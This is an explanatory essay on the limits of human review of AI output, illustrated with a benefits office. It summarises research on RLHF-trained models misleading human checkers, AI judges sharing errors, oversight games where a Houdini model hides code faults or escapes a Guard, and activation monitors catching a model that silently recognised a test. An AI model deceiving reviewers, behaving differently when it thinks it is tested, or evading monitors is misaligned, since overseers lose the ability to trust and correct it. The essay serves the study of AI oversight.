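At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important part of the work. Nobody has to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry generally understands. The auditors look for evidence that the staff understood the work when they approved it, so studying it afterwards doesn't count.

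After a failure, the company must stop releasing any system that depends on the contribution, even internally, until its staff can show they understand it. If a team fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. Staff can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The proposal forbids punishing individuals, partly to keep engineers from taking the blame for systems they can't control and partly to give them less reason to cheat.

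The audits test whether a team understands its agents' work, not whether the work is correct. A team could pass by explaining a flawed experiment well, or fail even though its agents had made no mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues consider understanding necessary because people who don't know what their agents have built are less likely to notice when something is wrong with it. They also cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. The prospect of an audit might therefore improve review even of work that auditors don't select.

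Competition is a serious obstacle, because a company that pauses until its engineers catch up may fall behind one that doesn't. Auditors who depend on the company for money or access may also hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want regulators eventually to require audits by accredited outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access similar to what employees have, but neither promise covers testing what staff understand.

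No company has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits, which would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of contributions would fail. Two auditors would spend about 1,000 hours between them over about three months, or roughly 45 hours per audit, and the company's staff would spend about 150 hours in total. If the pilot found no gaps, the staff might understand their work very well, or the auditors might be asking the wrong questions. The auditors could find out which by also interviewing a few volunteers who had deliberately not read their agents' code.

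## When reviewers cannot follow the output

Comprehension audits depend on engineers being able to understand their agents' work if they take the time. But reviewers cannot judge some outputs, however much time they have. If an AI predicts how a new benefit rule will affect employment in 2036, a caseworker could study the prediction for a month and still not know whether it is right.

More time may not help the reviewer, for four reasons. The work may require knowledge that the reviewer doesn't have, or its result may not be known for years. Training may have made the AI good at producing answers that look right to people. And if the reviewer asks a second AI to check, it may make the same mistakes as the first. A benefits office needs to know which of these problems it faces, because the remedies differ. It can hire a pensions lawyer to supply missing knowledge, but the lawyer can't tell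 it whether a forecast of employment in 2036 is right.

### Work beyond the reviewer's expertise

People can often recognise a right answer that they couldn't have found themselves, but not always. In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet gave raters three possible answers in random order. When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time on a dataset about deception by AI, and 16 percent on one about values. Choosing at random would have found it a third of the time. The wrong answer may have appealed to raters for the same reasons that Sonnet ranked it first, or Sonnet may have given better reasons for it.

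Someone who can't solve a problem may still be able to check a solution if the help is specific enough. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the AI judges that Elasky and colleagues tested, solved only 12.5 percent of the logic puzzles on its own, while the model it was judging solved 62.5 percent. A critic still clearly improved the judge's verdicts. The critic could point to an inconsistency in the proposed grid, and the judge could look at that part of the grid. Another judge, gpt-oss-20B, solved 59 percent of the programming problems on its own but gained nothing from a critic.

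A critic's objection helps a caseworker less when it takes as much expertise to judge as the AI's answer. Suppose the AI has applied a treaty on pensions for people who worked in two countries, and a critic reports that the AI misread an exception. A caseworker who has never studied the treaty may be unable to tell which is right.

Researchers measure this kind of difficulty with a method called *sandwiching*, which Elasky and colleagues trace to work from 2021 and 2022. Non-experts judge difficult questions with help from an AI, and the researchers compare the results with experts' answers. An office could test its caseworkers the same way, using pension disputes that a specialist has already settled. The method requires an expert who can supply the correct answers, so it no longer works once the AI knows more than any available expert.

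### Results that take years

The Swedish breast screening trial took almost five years to produce its final results, partly because doctors had to wait to see which cancers the screening had missed. A hospital that bought a new version of its AI every year would have been using its fifth by then, so the results would have described a system four versions old.

The effects of a policy can take even longer to appear. Suppose an AI recommends paying unemployment benefit for six months instead of nine, and predicts that more people will be in steady work five years later. A reviewer can't settle the question by rereading the AI's reasoning, because the evidence needed doesn't exist yet. Even after five years, the office will see only the results of the policy it chose, so it can't compare them directly with what the other policy would have produced.

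A track record is also slow to build. An office would need about 40 forecasts to have a good chance of telling an AI that is right 80 percent of the time from one that is right 60 percent. If the AI makes ten forecasts a year and each takes five years to come true or fail, getting all 40 results would take about nine years.

The office could learn more by trying the shorter period in some randomly chosen districts and measuring employment after six months. This would at least show whether the policy is going badly wrong. But six-month employment might rise because people took the first job on offer, and many of them could be out of work again by the fifth year.

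*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises a more general concern about this kind of work. It argues that AIs would need good judgment even where feedback is poor or missing, as it often is for strategic decisions. Developers can't easily train or test that judgment, because doing so requires the same feedback.

### Answers that training has made convincing

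Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters judge a sample of answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. If a wrong answer convinces the raters, the training rewards it as much as a right one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects the people who check a model's answers. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, and they could see the text and the model's argument. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. None of the participants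 knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

The training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but made the outputs hardly any more correct. The catch rates below are the share of wrong outputs that people did not approve:

| Task and source of the reward | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after | All judgments wrong before | All judgments wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
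| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbots | 53.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, people who checked the trained model's answers would have done better by tossing a coin.

The untrained model's errors were often easy to spot, for instance when an argument supported one answer at the start and the other at the end. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent, and their invented statistics and selective quotations were more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running a few tests, and wrong programs passed them. One such program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set, compared with 58.3 percent for the untrained model's attempt.

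The student raters tried at least as hard on the trained model's programs as on the untrained model's, spending slightly longer (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

More time might still have helped, because people without a time limit wrote the answer key. The experiment therefore shows that RLHF can increase the effort needed to find errors, but not that it can make them impossible to find. The models were also tiny by today's standards. But if an output is already near the limit of a reviewer's ability, a small increase in difficulty may prevent the reviewer from finding its errors.

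The reward caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics training, a critic delayed a similar problem. However, developers of a benefits tool may have neither an answer key nor a good enough critic.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Staff who can't check an AI's answer may ask a second AI. If the two agree, they may both be right or they may have made the same mistake, and staff can't tell which from the agreement alone.

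Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Accurate models often agree just because they are usually right, so a similarity score has to exclude the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, with unrelated errors, would both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so their results would match on 82 percent. If they actually match on 91 percent, which is halfway from 82 to 100, their similarity score is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own measure also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how much probability each gives it.

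The researchers then had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

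Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency. In that study, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong. These results are correlations from multiple-choice tests, and most of the models are now old, but the newer models that Shi and colleagues tested show the problem too. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60, compared with 0.41 for people and a model.

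Adding more checkers doesn't help much if they make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates that its panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with errors that similar would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent ones.

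One might hope to avoid this by taking the checker from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models that judged whether statements were true. Suppose two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false statements they see, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Then

share of false statements both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

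If two models each accept 20 percent of false statements and their errors are unrelated, both will accept the same 4 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8 percent. Using a checker from another model family that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2 percent. Using a more accurate checker, which accepts 10 percent of false statements, reduces it to 6.3 percent if the correlation stays at 0.36. Accuracy therefore helps more here, but the whole gain would disappear if the more accurate checker also raised the correlation to about 0.65.

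The measurements fit this arithmetic. Choosing two models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one set of tests, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the models' judgments, that share was slightly higher for models from different families than for models from the same family.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. An office could ask two models whether a claimant left a job with good cause, and separately whether the claimant left without good cause. If both models say yes to both questions, each has made at least one mistake. But if both consistently give the wrong answer, saying yes to one question and no to the other, the test cannot distinguish them from two models that are right. The test can therefore prove that a pair of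 checkers is unreliable, but passing it is little evidence that the pair is reliable.

### How success falls as the gap grows

These difficulties should all get worse as the AI's capabilities further exceed its overseer's. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this with games between AI models, in which one model, the Guard, plays the overseer and another, the Houdini, tries to get past it.

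They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, then

Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Each model got two ratings for every game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. A Guard has a 50 percent chance of winning against a Houdini with the same rating, and about a 9 percent chance against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A 400-point gap on that site means people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

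Skill at a game does not rise evenly with general ability. Below some level of ability, a player can't play at all, so small improvements make no difference, as with a toddler at chess. Above some higher level, a player already plays perfectly, as a good player does at noughts and crosses. Engels and colleagues assume that skill rises in a straight line between these levels, with a slope that can differ between Guards and Houdinis.

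| Game | What the Guard has to do | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, as five villagers, which other player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side after reading the arguments | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but at this gap the judge did barely better than guessing, which would be right half of the time.

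The percentages already include the benefit of overseeing in several steps, which the researchers call *nested scalable oversight*. A trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger, which then checks the next. Suppose the Houdini is 500 points stronger in general ability, but the game gives the Guard an advantage of 200 points. In a single step, the Guard is 300 points behind and wins 15 percent of the time. With two steps of 250 points, each Guard is only 50 points behind and wins 43 percent of the time, but both must win, which happens 18 percent of the time. With three steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 16 percent. People would check only the first model in the chain themselves, and an error they missed there could affect every later step.

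The slopes measure whether tools improve as fast as the systems they check. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis improved faster, but only because they more often wrote a hidden fault that worked, not because they hid it better. Where developers can choose how to oversee a system, they should therefore prefer methods in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the system it checks.

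The Guards were AI models, so a caseworker's chances could be quite different. The games were simple, the researchers told the Houdinis to deceive, and the calculation treats the steps as independent. The calculation still shows how quickly small risks add up. If oversight of each new system had a 99 percent chance of success, and one failure meant losing control for good, the chance of still being in control would fall to about half after 69 systems.

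### Proofs that a program can check

The strongest response to these problems comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) announced the result. The day after the models found the proof, there was a version in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

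Lean works because each step of a formal proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program checks the steps and rejects the proof if any of them breaks the rules. It gives a result at once, even if no person could follow the argument or read the whole proof in a lifetime. Persuasive wording doesn't affect the result, and the checker doesn't share the AI's misconceptions about waves because it only applies the rules. A proof can also cover every possible input, whereas the tests that Wen's misleading programs passed covered only a few.

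People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. A small mistake can make a statement true but worthless. For example, "every claimant who is both under 18 and over 70 receives the correct payment" is true whatever the office does, because no claimant is both. Reviewers must therefore read the statement, the definitions it uses and any assumptions the proof adds. This takes expertise, but the statement may be only one page long even when the proof runs to a thousand pages.

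A benefits office could use the same method for part of its work by asking for a proof that its payment software never pays more than the legal maximum, whatever a caseworker types in. The proof would not show whether somebody entered the claimant's income correctly or whether a doctor's letter is genuine.

Most of what matters in a welfare decision has no agreed formal definition. Two fair-minded referees may disagree about whether looking after a sick parent is good cause for leaving a job, and a legislature may have used the words "good cause" because it couldn't list every case. An AI could write a formal definition and prove that a refusal follows from it, but the referee would still have to decide whether the definition is right, which is most of the original question. Policies are even harder to formalize, because people disagree about what they should achieve.

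### Looking inside the model

If reviewers can't judge an output, they might learn something from how the model produced it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this record is becoming less complete. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

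Anthropic has therefore built tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Inside a language model, this activity consists of long lists of numbers, called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool, which they train as follows:

1. They record the activations at some point in the model's work.
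2. One copy of the model turns these numbers into a description in words.
3. A second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description.
4. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

The description has to contain information about the activations, or the second copy could not rebuild them. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so researchers need other evidence before they trust one. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model's activations indicated that it took a situation for a test, although it had not written this. They confirmed their findings with other methods. This matters to reviewers because a model that recognises tests may behave differently when it handles real claims.

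Lindsey thinks it becomes more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly as written reasoning becomes less complete. His team has moved from trying to explain a model completely to safety work that may be useful within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops.

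These tools are also better suited to finding concealment than honest mistakes. If a model has learned the wrong rule about pensions, its activations will probably contain the same wrong rule and no sign of an error. Wen and colleagues tried an activation-based detection method that had been almost perfect at catching a model with deliberately planted bad behaviour. The method did little better than chance on programs from their own model, which had become misleading without anyone intending it.

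Reading activations can still improve accuracy. In Gorbett's tests, when two models answered in writing, both accepted 13.3 percent of the false statements, while simple classifiers trained on their activations both accepted 9.1 percent. But the classifiers' errors were at least as closely correlated as those in the written answers, so reading the activations did not provide two independent checks.

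### What people can still decide

A person who can't check an answer can still decide what the AI should aim for. In the example of shorter unemployment benefits, a legislature doesn't have to understand the forecast to decide whether five years of steady work matters more than six weeks of hardship. But it needs an honest account of the alternatives, and an AI that describes them also influences the choice. Legislators should therefore get that account from more than one source, including the people whose benefits would stop.

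People can also decide how much risk to accept. If success would bring a gain *B* and failure would do harm *L*, going ahead is worthwhile on average only if the chance of failure is below *B* / (*B* + *L*). If failure would do nine times as much harm as success would do good, that limit is 10 percent. People should set *B* and *L*, since these values depend on what they care about. The chance of failure has to come from evidence such as the AI's record on similar questions, because reading a convincing answer won't reveal it.

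If the evidence is thin, the decision-makers can limit the harm by going ahead on a small scale. An office that can't follow an AI's plan for speeding up claims could try it in one of its 20 districts for three months, and return to the old system if too many people wait over six weeks. At worst, about a twentieth of claimants would suffer for a few months. But if a decision can't be tried on a small scale or reversed, and nobody can estimate the chance of failure, there is a strong case against going ahead.

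The hardest decision is when to rely on the AI's judgment altogether. Redwood Research calls this deferring and notes that it can happen one task at a time. An office might defer to an AI on calculating payments, where it can compare the AI's results with thousands of past cases, while people continue to decide what counts as good cause. Full deference is the extreme case, in which AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing the risks and choosing the strategy. Even then, Redwood Research wants people to keep control of long-term questions of value, such as how the world should be governed, and wants the AIs to remain open to human correction.

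Redwood Research thinks that rushing into full deference to AIs would be hugely risky, but may be the best option if competition leaves no time for anything safer. In that case it would defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, since stronger ones would be harder to oversee. It hopes that the first AIs would make their successors more trustworthy, so the first ones would not have to be perfect. It guesses that, with a good start and about a month's lead over outside threats, the AIs would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks.

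That guess depends mostly on the condition of a good start. Redwood Research mostly sets aside, as a separate problem, the possibility that the AIs are secretly working against people, and it admits that nobody could effectively check the AIs' work on making later AIs trustworthy. People would therefore have to base their decision to defer on easier tasks whose results they could check, and hope that the AIs behave as well on the others.

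An office faces a much smaller version of the same choice, but it can reverse its decision. Before it hands over a task, it should decide what evidence would make it take the task back, and it should keep enough people who can still do the work.
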